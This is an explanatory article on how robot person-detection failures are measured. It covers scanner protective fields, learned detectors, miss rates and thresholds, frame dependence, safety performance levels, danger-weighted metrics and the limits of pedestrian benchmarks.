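# Measuring how often robots fail to detect people

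## How robots detect people and why a miss is dangerous

In robotics, person detection means using sensor data to determine whether a person is near a machine, and where. Mobile robots, robot arms, driverless tractors and automated vehicles use it to slow down or stop for people. When the detector reports nobody, the machine carries on as planned. If someone is there, only their own alertness or a second safety device can prevent a collision.

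For decades manufacturers mostly avoided the problem by keeping people and robots apart. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts some of the deaths that led to this practice. In January 1979 the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams in a Ford plant in Michigan, where he had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. Fences, keep-out zones and sensors followed. Separation is still common. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* reports that many of Amazon's robots work inside restricted areas, although a newer model, Proteus, moves through spaces it shares with staff. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people in September 2026. Without a fence, protecting people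 depends largely on the robot detecting them.

### From sensor to brake

A robot that carries goods along a warehouse aisle usually has a laser scanner as its safety sensor. The scanner sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The control system defines a zone around the robot, called the protective field, and brakes when something enters it. According to *Field switching and Personnel detection*, from the manual of the robot maker MiR, the robot stops for any obstacle wider than about 70 mm inside the field and stays stopped until the field has been clear for at least two seconds. The field grows with the robot's speed and payload, and it bends in the direction the robot is turning.

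The sensor maker SICK stresses in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* that the size of the field depends on reaction time as well as braking distance. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second whose scanner and controller together take half a second to respond travels 75 centimetres before the brakes engage. If the robot detects a person too late to stop before reaching them, it has effectively failed to detect them.

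A camera's images need more processing before they can trigger the brake. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical first half of this process for a warehouse robot. A single colour camera streams images, or frames. A neural network from YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, draws a box around each person it finds and attaches a confidence score. Further networks estimate the person's position in three dimensions and the direction of their head. The pipeline runs at 20 frames per second on a consumer graphics card, but Haug and colleagues have so far tried it only in simulation, with one virtual worker.

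Software normally discards every box that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame into one path per person. It uses the path to estimate where somebody is heading, and it can also bridge a frame or two in which the detector reported nothing. Finally, a stop rule compares the person's position with a set of zones. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project on robot arms, the arm runs at full speed while people are far away, slows when someone enters a middle zone and stops when someone enters the inner one. A factory cell in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) has a similar rule, based on a neural network's estimate of how much of each zone is occupied. If the estimate for the outer zone exceeds 0.1%, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed. It halts if the estimate for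 any other zone exceeds 0.1%. The developers call the monitor a research prototype and claim no certification for it.

Designers often put a separate safety controller between the perception software and the brakes. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes this for orchard machines, with cameras and lidar (laser ranging) feeding a controller that commands the emergency stop. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, Agility's humanoid, Digit 5, uses learned software and several sensors to detect people, and a dedicated controller to trigger the response. Even an extremely reliable controller cannot respond to a person if none of its inputs indicate that someone is there.

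### What a learned detector does differently

The "personnel detection" of a laser scanner reacts to anything wide enough, whether a leg or a pallet, without distinguishing people from objects. This is an advantage for safety, because the robot will stop for a worker who is crouching, wearing a welding suit or carrying a large box, as long as some part of the worker or the load crosses the scanning plane. The gaps in detection are mostly physical, and a manufacturer can list them in advance. MiR's *Obstacle detection* lists glass, reflective surfaces, overhangs above the height of the scanner and objects below it. The company also warns that the protective fields do not account for feet, which the robot may run over.

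The drawback is that the robot stops for everything, so an arm that automated vehicles pass all day in a production hall loses much of its output. PROTECT therefore uses a learned detector, one trained on labelled images, to tell people from vehicles. The arm can then keep its speed when a vehicle approaches and slow down only for a person.

That gain brings a new kind of failure: the network can score a person below the threshold even when the camera works, the light is good and the person is in full view. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues sort the dangerous cases from their own laboratory into three groups in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. Some people were partly hidden, for instance behind a box they were carrying. Others were in unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe, which common training data underrepresent because they mostly show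 people standing or walking upright. A third group looked unlike the people in the training images, for example because of protective clothing. As a fallback, the team added conventional motion detection, which involves no learning and reacts to any movement in the scene. It should catch many of the people the network misses, but is unlikely to catch someone lying still on the floor.

### Counting hits and misses

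Measuring how often a detector fails requires ground truth, a reference record of where people really were. Human annotators usually produce it by going through recorded images and drawing a box around every person. A comparison of the detector's output with this record has four possible outcomes:

- a true positive: a person is present and the detector reports them;
- a false negative, or missed detection: a person is present and the detector reports none there;
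- a false positive, or false alarm: the detector reports a person where there is none;
- a true negative: nobody is present and the detector reports nobody.

Three ratios summarise the counts. Recall is the share of people present whom the detector found, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. The miss rate is the share it did not find, or one minus recall. Precision is the share of reported people who were real, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives. None of these ratios uses true negatives, which is convenient because the places in an image where a person is absent are not countable. True negatives are countable only for yes-or-no questions, such as whether anybody is in the protective field.

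Kurzidem and colleagues tested a detector on 2,520 frames in which annotators had marked 7,532 people. The detector missed 1,897 of them, so its recall was about 75% and its miss rate about 25%. A miss rate depends on the test images as well as the detector, and the team had deliberately filled this set with hard cases, including people who were fully covered. The result therefore does not mean that a worker on an ordinary shift would go undetected a quarter of the time.

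It also applies only to a particular threshold. The invented counts below are for one detector run on the same 10,000 frames at three thresholds. In 1,000 of the frames a person is in the protective field, and in the other 9,000 nobody is.

| Confidence threshold | True positives | Missed detections | False alarms | True negatives | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 880 | 120 | 20 | 8,980 | 12% | 98% |
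| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 100 | 8,900 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 990 | 10 | 900 | 8,100 | 1% | 52% |

Lowering the threshold lets through more boxes, some containing people the stricter setting missed and others containing coats, posters or stacked crates. In the table, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 removes 110 missed detections and adds 880 false alarms. Laser scanners have a comparable setting, the number of repeated scans that must agree before the device reacts. Raising it filters out dust and other stray reflections, but The Robot Report warns that it also lengthens the response time, and that too high a value may let a person pass undetected through the field of a vertically mounted scanner.

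Lowering the detection threshold to reduce misses can cause so many false alarms that the robot cannot move. Suppose the robot in the example processes ten frames per second, so that the 9,000 empty frames last 15 minutes. At the lowest threshold, the 900 false alarms would occur once a second if they were evenly spread. Under a rule like MiR's, which requires two clear seconds before a restart, the robot, once stopped, would never restart. The detector would still miss a person in ten frames.

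Unnecessary stops can also undermine safety. Hackaday describes workers' habit of bypassing protective devices despite briefings and drills. Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, died in a Japanese plant in 1981 after hopping over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. False alarms played no part in his death, but a safeguard that interrupts the work every few seconds gives people a strong reason to switch it off. An abrupt stop is also not the best response for every machine. Digit 5 can step aside, stand still or lower itself into a sitting position, depending on the human presence it detects. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes this graded behaviour as a replacement for the older pattern of shutting down suddenly and then restarting.

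### From single frames to encounters

Developers usually compare detectors on a benchmark, a fixed, labelled dataset with a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark score applies to a robot only as far as the benchmark images resemble the robot's operating conditions, which are the places, people, weather, light and speeds for which somebody has approved it. Kurzidem and colleagues listed each of their operating conditions, including a human walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Standards also limit the conditions they cover. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), a final draft of the safety standard ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks, does not cover the additional hazards of freezers, extreme climates or zones open to the public.

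The frame is also an awkward unit for safety. A more useful unit is the encounter, one continuous period in which one person is where the robot must react to them. Haug and colleagues simulated an encounter in which a worker walks across a robot's path. It lasts 25 seconds, or 1,500 frames at 60 frames per second. A detector might miss the worker in 75 of those frames. If the misses are scattered, the tracker bridges the gaps and the robot brakes in time. If they are consecutive, the worker disappears from the robot's data for 1.25 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels almost two metres. The miss rate per frame is 5% in both cases, but only the consecutive misses are likely to cause a missed encounter, in which the robot does not react in time because it did not perceive the person.

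### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

Machine safety engineers set limits on dangerous failures per hour of operation. The dangerous failure rate (PFH) is the average frequency per hour with which a safety function, such as stopping for a person, fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. ISO 13849 sorts safety functions by this rate into performance levels (PL) from a to e, the strictest, and IEC 61508 sorts them into safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Designers choose the level based on whether an injury would be irreversible, how often people are in the danger zone and whether they could still get out of the way, according to IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers. For driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4 requires PL d both for detecting people and for controlling the brakes, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for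 Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). PL d means between 10^-7 and 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour, according to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and SIL 2 covers the same range. At the upper end, which is one failure in a million hours, a single robot running without interruption would fail dangerously once every 114 years on average, and a fleet of a thousand would have one such failure about every six weeks.

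These classes were developed for hardware. Engineers calculate the rate from the lifetimes of components, the effectiveness of self-tests and the redundancy of the circuit. These factors describe random failures. IFA treats systematic faults, which are present in a system from its design, separately, with measures to avoid and control them. When a network fails to detect a crouching worker, no part has broken, so the reliability of its processor can't be used to estimate how often this will happen.

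Kurzidem and colleagues nevertheless tried to relate their detector's miss rate to hourly failure limits. They chose the less strict limit of PL b, fewer than 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, which a miss rate of 0.2518 does not meet. So they considered combining several consecutive frames and counting a failure only if the detector missed the person in all of them. Since 0.2518 to the ninth power is about 4 × 10^-6, nine frames appear to be enough.

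The calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent, as the team points out. Frames of a person tying a shoe are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that misses the pose in one frame will probably miss it in the next eight. The result is also a probability per group of nine frames, while the limit applies per hour. At 20 frames per second, an hour contains 8,000 such groups, so with somebody continuously in view the detector would miss a whole group about once in 30 hours, even if every frame were independent. Not every half-second gap is dangerous, but the limit allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

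In *Performance Evaluation of Human Detection Systems for Robot Safety*, Shackleford, Cheok and colleagues (2016) set out to define and test quantitative measures to help users judge whether a detection system protects people well enough for them to work beside industrial robots. Learned detectors have made it harder to judge whether dangerous misses are rare enough, because their failures depend on who is in front of the camera and what that person is doing.

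## What counts as a missed person, and which misses are dangerous

The miss rate of a robot depends on what the evaluator counts as a miss. There are four levels to choose from between the camera and the brake:

- frame: the person is in view and the detector reports nobody there (a missed detection);
- track: the tracker has no path for the person, because it never started one or dropped it after too many empty frames;
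- encounter: the robot does not react in time to a person it did not perceive (a missed encounter);
- stop decision: the person is so close that the robot must stop, and the control software lets it carry on.

A miss at one level doesn't always cause a miss at another. A tracker can keep following a person through a frame in which the detector missed them. The detector can also find a person, but the robot doesn't stop because its software overestimates how far away they are.

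### When a box counts as a hit

Scoring a frame means deciding whether a detector's box matches a person marked by an annotator. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the detector's box and the annotator's box overlap divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 means the boxes coincide, and 0 means they do not overlap. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, name 0.5 and 0.7 as the common thresholds for a hit.

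If a detector draws a box of the right size but too far to one side, an overlap threshold of 0.5 still counts it as a hit when it is off by up to a third of the person's width. At a threshold of 0.7, the limit is about 18%. For someone half a metre wide, that is 17 centimetres at 0.5 and 9 centimetres at 0.7. If the boxes around people of that width were always 12 centimetres off, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would change the detector's miss rate from zero to 100%, although the offset would hardly affect when a robot brakes.

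Some hits are more dangerous than these near misses. A box around only the upper half of a standing worker has an IoU of 0.5, which is enough to count as a hit. But if the software estimates distance by assuming the bottom of the box is where the worker's feet touch the floor, it will place the worker too far away and the robot may brake late.

Evaluators also differ in how they treat a box that falls short of the threshold. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) matches a detected vehicle to a real one if their centres are within 2.0 metres. A detection that is 2.1 metres off counts as two errors, a missed vehicle and a phantom one, even though a real driving system could cope with the offset.

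Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) define a miss more narrowly in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The paper presents a complete safety case for its detector, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the detector is safe enough for a stated use. They count a miss only if the detector draws no box at all, and they treat a box with an IoU below 0.5 as a false alarm. They point out that emergency braking would be the right response to a loosely boxed pedestrian on a collision course.

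SMIRK's measured miss rate depends on the definition of a miss. In 16,838 images of a child more than 80 metres away, which is further than SMIRK is required to detect people, the system produced 507 false alarms, mostly loose boxes around the child. The published counts of 12,803 hits and 4,035 misses add up to 16,838, so the misses apparently include the loose boxes, which the written definition excludes. Counted this way, the miss rate is 24%, compared with about 21% under the written definition.

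### Scattered and persistent misses

Suppose three detectors are each tested on 100 people, with each person in view for 15 frames. Each detector misses the person in 150 of the 1,500 frames, so all three have a recall of 90%.

| Detector | Pattern of misses | Recall | People never detected | Missed encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one or two frames for every person | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| B | all 15 frames for ten people | 90% | 10 | 10 |
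| C | the first five frames for 30 people | 90% | 0 | between 0 and 30 |

Detector A's gaps are short enough for a tracker to fill. Detector B never detects ten of the people, so the robot would drive on as if they were not there. Benchmarks that score each frame separately would still rank the two detectors equally.

Detector C eventually finds everyone, but it finds 30 people late. At ten frames per second, the robot has half a second less to react. Whether the delay leads to a missed encounter depends on how much room the robot had left. An evaluation therefore needs to record whether the detector found each person and when it first did so.

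### Confirming a detection over several frames

A common way to suppress false alarms is to act only when the detector has found a person in at least x of the last n frames. If its recall is r and the frames are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability that the system confirms a person who is really there:

P(confirmed) = Σ (from k = x to n) C(n, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(n − k)

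Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of n. With 95% recall and a three-in-five rule, the system would fail to confirm a real person in about 0.12% of cases. A false alarm that appears at random in 1% of frames would pass the same rule about once in 100,000 groups of five. The rule seems to reduce both kinds of error but adds a delay of at least three frames.

These figures, like the nine-frame calculation by Kurzidem and colleagues, are far too optimistic if the frames are not independent. Under the most lenient rule, one detection in ten frames is enough. A detector that misses 5% of frames independently would miss a person in all ten with a probability of 0.05^10, or about 10^-13. If the frames are fully dependent, so that a person missed once is missed every time, the probability is still 5%.

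Real detectors miss some people at random from frame to frame and others persistently, and even a small share of persistent misses accounts for most of the people missed in every frame. Suppose a detector never recognises 1% of people, perhaps because of their clothing or posture, and misses everyone else at random in about 4% of frames. Its miss rate per frame is still about 5%. But over ten frames it will miss about 1% of people completely, which is about a hundred billion times the rate expected if every miss were independent. Adding more frames barely changes this, because they show the same person in the same clothes.

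### Requirements for frames and sequences in SMIRK

Borg and colleagues wrote requirements for single frames and for short sequences. SMIRK is meant to brake a car on a country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The main requirements for single frames are:

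- the detector identifies at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres;
- it misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres;
- it produces no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

SMIRK's requirement for sequences is that in 99% of groups of five consecutive frames, the detector must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. Five frames last half a second at SMIRK's ten frames per second.

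Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on simulated figures that it had not seen in training. They tested it alone and with an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as cones and pyramids.

| Result within 80 metres | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | 210 | 2,972 |
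| False alarms | 330 | 23 |
| Groups of five frames with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector's misses were not independent. It missed 210 of about 152,000 images that contained a pedestrian. If these misses had been scattered at random, only about 0.002% of the groups of images would have contained two or more misses. The actual share was about 70 times higher, even though the images came from a simulator with ideal weather and one pedestrian at a time.

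The anomaly detector, which was designed to reject unfamiliar objects, removed most of the false alarms but multiplied the misses by 14. Across all distances it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were in images of the only man in the test set, a construction worker who was absent from the training data.

With the anomaly detector switched on, SMIRK does not meet the sequence requirement as written, because 2.3% of groups fail and the limit is 1%. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as met because their results table uses a limit of 3%, which may be an oversight.

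Even the stricter version would not directly limit missed encounters, because the permitted 1% of groups could all come from a few pedestrians whom the detector misses entirely. To cover whole encounters, Borg and colleagues also defined 25 simulated scenarios in which the car must brake for a pedestrian and 13 in which it must not brake for an object.

### From detections to stop decisions

Whether a robot stops depends on the detector, the person's estimated position and the stop rule. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) set out to measure how much each contributes. They used public videos in which annotators had marked pedestrians' positions on the ground, except for some pedestrians near the edges of the image. They placed simulated, stationary robots on a one-metre grid across the area where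 people walked. In the main comparison, a robot had to stop whenever a pedestrian came within half a metre.

A standard YOLO detector searched each annotated frame for people, and a tracker smoothed their positions and bridged up to two missed detections. The detector's recall was only 0.43 in a scene called Zara01 and 0.26 in another called Hotel. The best of three methods for estimating positions led to the following miss rates:

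| What counts as a miss | Zara01 | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does not find a pedestrian in a frame | 57% | 74% |
| The software does not call for a stop at a moment when a particular pedestrian is too close | 57% | 78% |
| The software never calls for a stop during the whole period in which that pedestrian is too close | 45% | 71% |
| The robot does not stop at a moment when anybody is too close | 41% | 71% |

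The third row is close to a count of missed encounters but more lenient, because a last-moment stop counts as a success. Bystanders improve the figures in the last row, because a robot stops if any pedestrian triggers it, which can also protect people the detector has missed.

The first two figures for Zara01 agree partly by coincidence. The tracker filled some of the detector's gaps, but wrong positions caused new misses. The software did not call for a stop at 56.7% of dangerous moments. People with no position estimate accounted for 33.0 percentage points of this, and people whom the software had put in the wrong place accounted for the other 23.7. Recall would not count the second group as missed, because the detector had found them.

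Taiwo and Ekechi also compared two stop rules. One uses the full distance on the ground, as in the table. The other, from an earlier experiment of theirs, uses the sideways distance as seen by the camera and ignores depth. Sideways distance is never greater than the full distance, so with exact positions this rule cannot miss anyone. It also stops the robot for people who are far away but in line with it.

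To isolate this effect, Taiwo and Ekechi gave the sideways rule the annotated positions, with no detector involved. It missed no danger in any of three scenes at any of four stopping distances, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were justified. The cause is geometric. The robot should stop for people inside a circle around it, but the rule makes it stop for everyone in a strip that runs the whole depth of the scene. If people are spread evenly, the justified share is the area of the circle divided by the area of the strip:

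justified share = π · (τ + R) / (2 · D)

With a stopping distance τ of 0.5 metres, a robot radius R of 0.3 metres and a scene depth D of 10 metres, about 13% of stops would be justified, and better perception would not change this.

With the real detections in Zara01, switching from the full distance to the sideways rule cut the robot's misses from 40.6% to 13.0% without any change to the detector. The share of time it stood still unnecessarily rose from 1.1% to 20.6%, and in some of the cases it no longer missed, a different, harmless person had triggered the stop. In their earlier experiment, with a single participant, Taiwo and Ekechi had found no missed dangers but unnecessary stops in 65% of frames. Because both figures depend so much on the geometry of the stopping rule, such a result is weak evidence of the detector's quality.

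A third rule added a safety margin of twice the estimated position error to the full distance. It reduced the robot's misses in Zara01 to 15.1%, and the robot was stopped unnecessarily for 11.7% of the time. The margin worked well only when the position estimates were accurate. With the least accurate method, it multiplied unnecessary stops by 2.4 to 3.3.

These miss rates do not apply to working robots. Fixed cameras recorded the pedestrians from above, a view the detector had not been trained on, and the robots were simulated discs that never moved. Taiwo and Ekechi also used the annotations to assign each detection to the right pedestrian, which removed one source of tracking errors. The method applies more widely than the numbers. Running the same stop rule once with real detections and once with annotated positions shows how many errors come from perception and how many from the rule.

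### Weighting misses by danger

A person who steps in front of a fast vehicle is in more danger than someone standing beside a slow one. Sorting misses into dangerous and harmless ones by a fixed stopping distance ignores this difference. People who judge detectors take such differences into account even when told not to. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants sequences of ten images with people near railway tracks. Müller had manually highlighted in red the people a detector had supposedly found. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated the detector's performance from 0 to 100.

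The average rating was 95 when the detector found everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. The missed person's position had the largest effect. When the detector missed people who were hard to see, the average was 36 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. Müller had explicitly told the participants that the detector could not assess danger and only had to find people.

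The duration of a miss influenced participants' ratings less than it should have. The average rating was 69 when the detector missed someone in two of the ten images, 56 when it missed them in three, and 58 when it missed them in all ten. Ratings also depended on how participants were questioned, since they rated a sequence with misses lower as a whole than they rated its images on average. Safety assessors may judge differently, but these results are a reason not to rely on an overall impression of a video.

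A formula at least makes the weights explicit. EPSM, the environmental perception safety metric that Gamerdinger and colleagues developed for automated driving, combines the likelihood of a collision with the severity of the resulting injury. For vehicles, the likelihood score, which they call criticality (C), depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC), the time until two objects would collide if they kept moving as they are:

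C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

C is about 0.99 when the time is one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind.

Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so the metric does not rely on a predicted path for them. Each pedestrian has a circular danger zone whose radius is the distance they cover in four seconds, about five to six metres at walking pace. If the vehicle is closer than that, C is 1. The severity score (I) comes from accident statistics and rises with the speed of the vehicle and the age of the pedestrian. Multiplying the two scores gives the weight of a miss, w = C · I, and the object safety score for a frame is:

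S = 1 − (16 · w0 + 4 · w1 + w2 + … + wn) / (16 · c0 + 4 · c1 + c2 + … + cn)

The c terms are the criticalities of the same objects. The factors of 16 and 4 are meant to make the worst misses count most, so the objects must be sorted by decreasing weight, although Gamerdinger and colleagues write "increasing". Detected objects must add nothing to the numerator, because otherwise a perfect detector could not score 1.

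A scene might contain nine harmless objects (C = 0) and one pedestrian directly in front of the car (C = 1, I = 0.9). A detector that misses any one of the ten has a recall of 90%. It scores 1 if the missed object is harmless, but 1 − 14.4/16, or 0.1, if it is the pedestrian.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 4,995 frames from 159 scenarios that each end in a collision between two vehicles. They simulated the detector statistically so they could control its errors. Its mean recall was 0.950, but its mean object safety score was 0.697, and its lowest safety score was 0.019. In one scenario, the detector missed a car coming from the left. As the car approached, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The full metric also scores lane detection, which matters less for a robot in a warehouse.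 Because the collisions were between vehicles, the test provides little evidence of how well the pedestrian zone works.

Kaul and colleagues measure danger by the braking effort needed to avoid a collision. For each frame in which the detector misses a vehicle, they calculate how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid hitting it. If the missed vehicle keeps a constant speed, their equations reduce to:

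a = Δv² / (2 · (d − Δv · t))

Here a is the necessary deceleration, Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing, d is the distance and t is the reaction time. The full formula also includes the missed vehicle's acceleration. The highest value of a during a miss is the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR).

The same formula works for a robot. Suppose a robot approaches a stationary person at 1.5 metres per second and takes half a second to react. If it detects the person from two metres away, it has to brake at 0.9 m/s² to avoid hitting them. If it detects them from one metre away, it has to brake at 4.5 m/s². A miss that ends at two metres is therefore much less serious than one that lasts until the robot is a metre away.

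Kaul and colleagues applied the metric to three detection systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, evaluating only cars and trucks. Depending on the system and type of vehicle, 70% to 84% of the missed vehicles in nuScenes were "safe" by their definition, meaning an MDR below 2 m/s². They also calculated the sideways acceleration needed to steer around a missed vehicle, because braking effort alone can exaggerate the danger. In one case, a missed car directly ahead would have required emergency braking at 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have avoided it.

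### How far the weights can be trusted

Both metrics can give a miss the wrong weight because they rely on assumptions about how everyone will move and how the vehicle will respond. For example, a pedestrian assumed to be out of danger may turn around, or the vehicle may be unable to change lanes.

The results from Kaul and colleagues considerably strengthen this objection. Their software checks whether a collision is possible before calculating the braking effort. One version of the check covers everywhere that both vehicles could go within moderate limits on acceleration, braking and steering. Another uses a single predicted path for each vehicle. With the same detections in nuScenes, the broad check led to 2,946 misses classed as critical or worse, and the narrow one to 47.

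Neither number is a reliable count of dangerous misses. Under the broad check, about 90% of the missed cars counted as critical were off the automated car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. The narrow check can leave out collisions that happen because someone changes course. The count also depends on the metric. Of the missed vehicles with an MDR above 3 m/s², 42% never had a TTC below two seconds, so a filter using that TTC threshold would have discarded them.

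Recorded data can also understate the danger of a miss. In one example, a detector missed the vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds. The calculated braking effort peaked at 2.4 m/s², then fell to zero because both vehicles in the recording slowed down and stopped. A car relying on this detector would have had no reason to slow down, so the true danger was probably greater than the metric indicates.

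Kaul and colleagues reply that developers can replace the motion model with a better predictor, or with a map that shows which vehicles are in the same lane, without changing the rest of the calculation. They recommend the scores for finding errors worth investigating and say that the scores are unsuitable for safety certification. This is a good defence of the metric as a screening tool, since an engineer with thousands of misses needs a way to choose which to review first. It does not help someone who needs a miss rate for an approval decision, because replacing the motion model can change the number of critical misses by a factor of 60.

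The severity scores in EPSM also depend on the machine. They come from collisions between cars and pedestrians, in which impact speed largely determines the injury. A slow robot arm can kill by crushing someone against a rack, and a model based on impact speed would underestimate that danger.

The pedestrian zone is more useful for robots because it makes no assumption about which way a person will walk. An evaluator can use the robot's speed, reaction time and braking distance, along with a maximum walking speed, to calculate the area in which a person could come into contact with the robot before it stops. Every miss inside that area counts in full, whatever the person seemed about to do, and the weights only determine which misses engineers investigate first.

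## What benchmark scores measure and what they leave out

Researchers build most benchmarks without a particular robot in mind. The scoring rules therefore usually give every person in the test images the same weight, however close they are to the camera, and combine the results at many confidence thresholds into one number.

### Average precision and log-average miss rate

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall. The evaluator lowers the confidence threshold step by step and plots precision against recall. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

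AP = ∫ p(r) dr ≈ Σ (r_k − r_(k−1)) · p_k

Here r_k and p_k are the recall and precision at the k-th threshold, and r_0 is zero. A perfect detector has an AP of 1. AP50 is the AP when a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as a hit. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over several object classes. The version used for COCO, a popular general-purpose benchmark, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

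The log-average miss rate (LAMR) is more common for pedestrians, and *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) still ranks detectors by it. The evaluator picks nine false alarm rates between 0.01 and 1 per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each one, they find the most lenient threshold that does not exceed it and note the miss rate, m. LAMR is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates, so lower is better:

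LAMR = exp((ln m_1 + ln m_2 + … + ln m_9) / 9)

The invented detector from the first section, which ran on 10,000 frames at three thresholds, can serve as an example for both scores.

| Confidence threshold | Recall | Miss rate | Precision | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88% | 12% | 97.8% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 90.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 52.4% | 0.09 |

With only these three points, AP is about 0.88 · 0.978 + 0.07 · 0.905 + 0.04 · 0.524, or 94%. The miss rate at the four lowest false alarm rates (0.01 to 0.056) comes from the middle threshold, and the miss rate at the other five (0.1 to 1) comes from the lowest threshold, so the LAMR is exp((4 · ln 0.05 + 5 · ln 0.01) / 9), or 2.0%.

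A robot maker cannot tell from either score how many people the detector will miss at the threshold they choose. At a threshold of 0.7, this detector misses 12% of people, six times its LAMR. The LAMR excludes this threshold because its false alarm rate is below the range the score covers. At ten frames per second, that range runs from one false alarm every ten seconds to ten per second. A rule that requires several detections in a row will remove many of these false alarms, and others will lie outside the protective field. Even so, a robot that has to get work done will often need a higher threshold than any the LAMR includes.

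AP can also hide large differences in recall. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors on images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. YOLOX had the highest mAP, 49.5%, and DINO the lowest, 27.8%, but their average recall was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.5%. Among people who appeared large in the image, who are usually the closest, DINO's average recall was 73.1% and YOLOX's only 56.0%. Average recall doesn't account for false alarms, so DINO is not necessarily the better choice for a robot.

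### Who is missing from the "reasonable" subset

Researchers often report the LAMR for CityPersons, a dataset of 5,000 urban street images. They usually report it only for the "reasonable" subset, which contains people who are at least 65% visible and whose bounding box is at least 50 pixels tall. Missing anyone else doesn't affect a detector's score.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, list the published scores of ten detectors from 2018 to 2022. Four of them show how much the choice of subset matters:

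| Detector | LAMR, reasonable subset | LAMR, people less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|
| F2DNet | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| BGCNet | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 11.0% | 49.3% |

F2DNet had the lowest score of the ten on the reasonable subset, but its score for mostly hidden people was almost four times as high. The ranking also changed, with BGCNet slightly ahead of Cascade R-CNN on the reasonable subset but well behind it for mostly hidden people.

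For an indoor robot, the occlusion limit matters more than the size limit. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-metre pedestrian 22 metres from the camera is about 190 pixels tall, so the same person would be 50 pixels tall at around 84 metres. With a wide-angle camera that makes people appear a fifth as large, that distance would be 17 metres, still much further than a slow robot needs to see. But a person lying on the floor would drop below 50 pixels at about three metres if their body took up only 30 centimetres of height in the camera's view.

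The occlusion limit excludes partly hidden people at any distance. A worker standing behind a waist-high stack of crates is roughly half visible, so the subset leaves them out even if they are about to step into the robot's path. Feifel and colleagues show a similar street scene, in which the subset omits a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

### What a good score would mean for one shift

Newer results are hard to compare with F2DNet's 8.7% because they use different measures. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) describes a small detector for crowded scenes that has an AP50 of 62.1% on CityPersons, with a recall of 52.9% and a precision of 79.7%. At that setting it misses 47% of the people scored, but that is the miss rate at one threshold, while F2DNet's LAMR averages the miss rates at nine.

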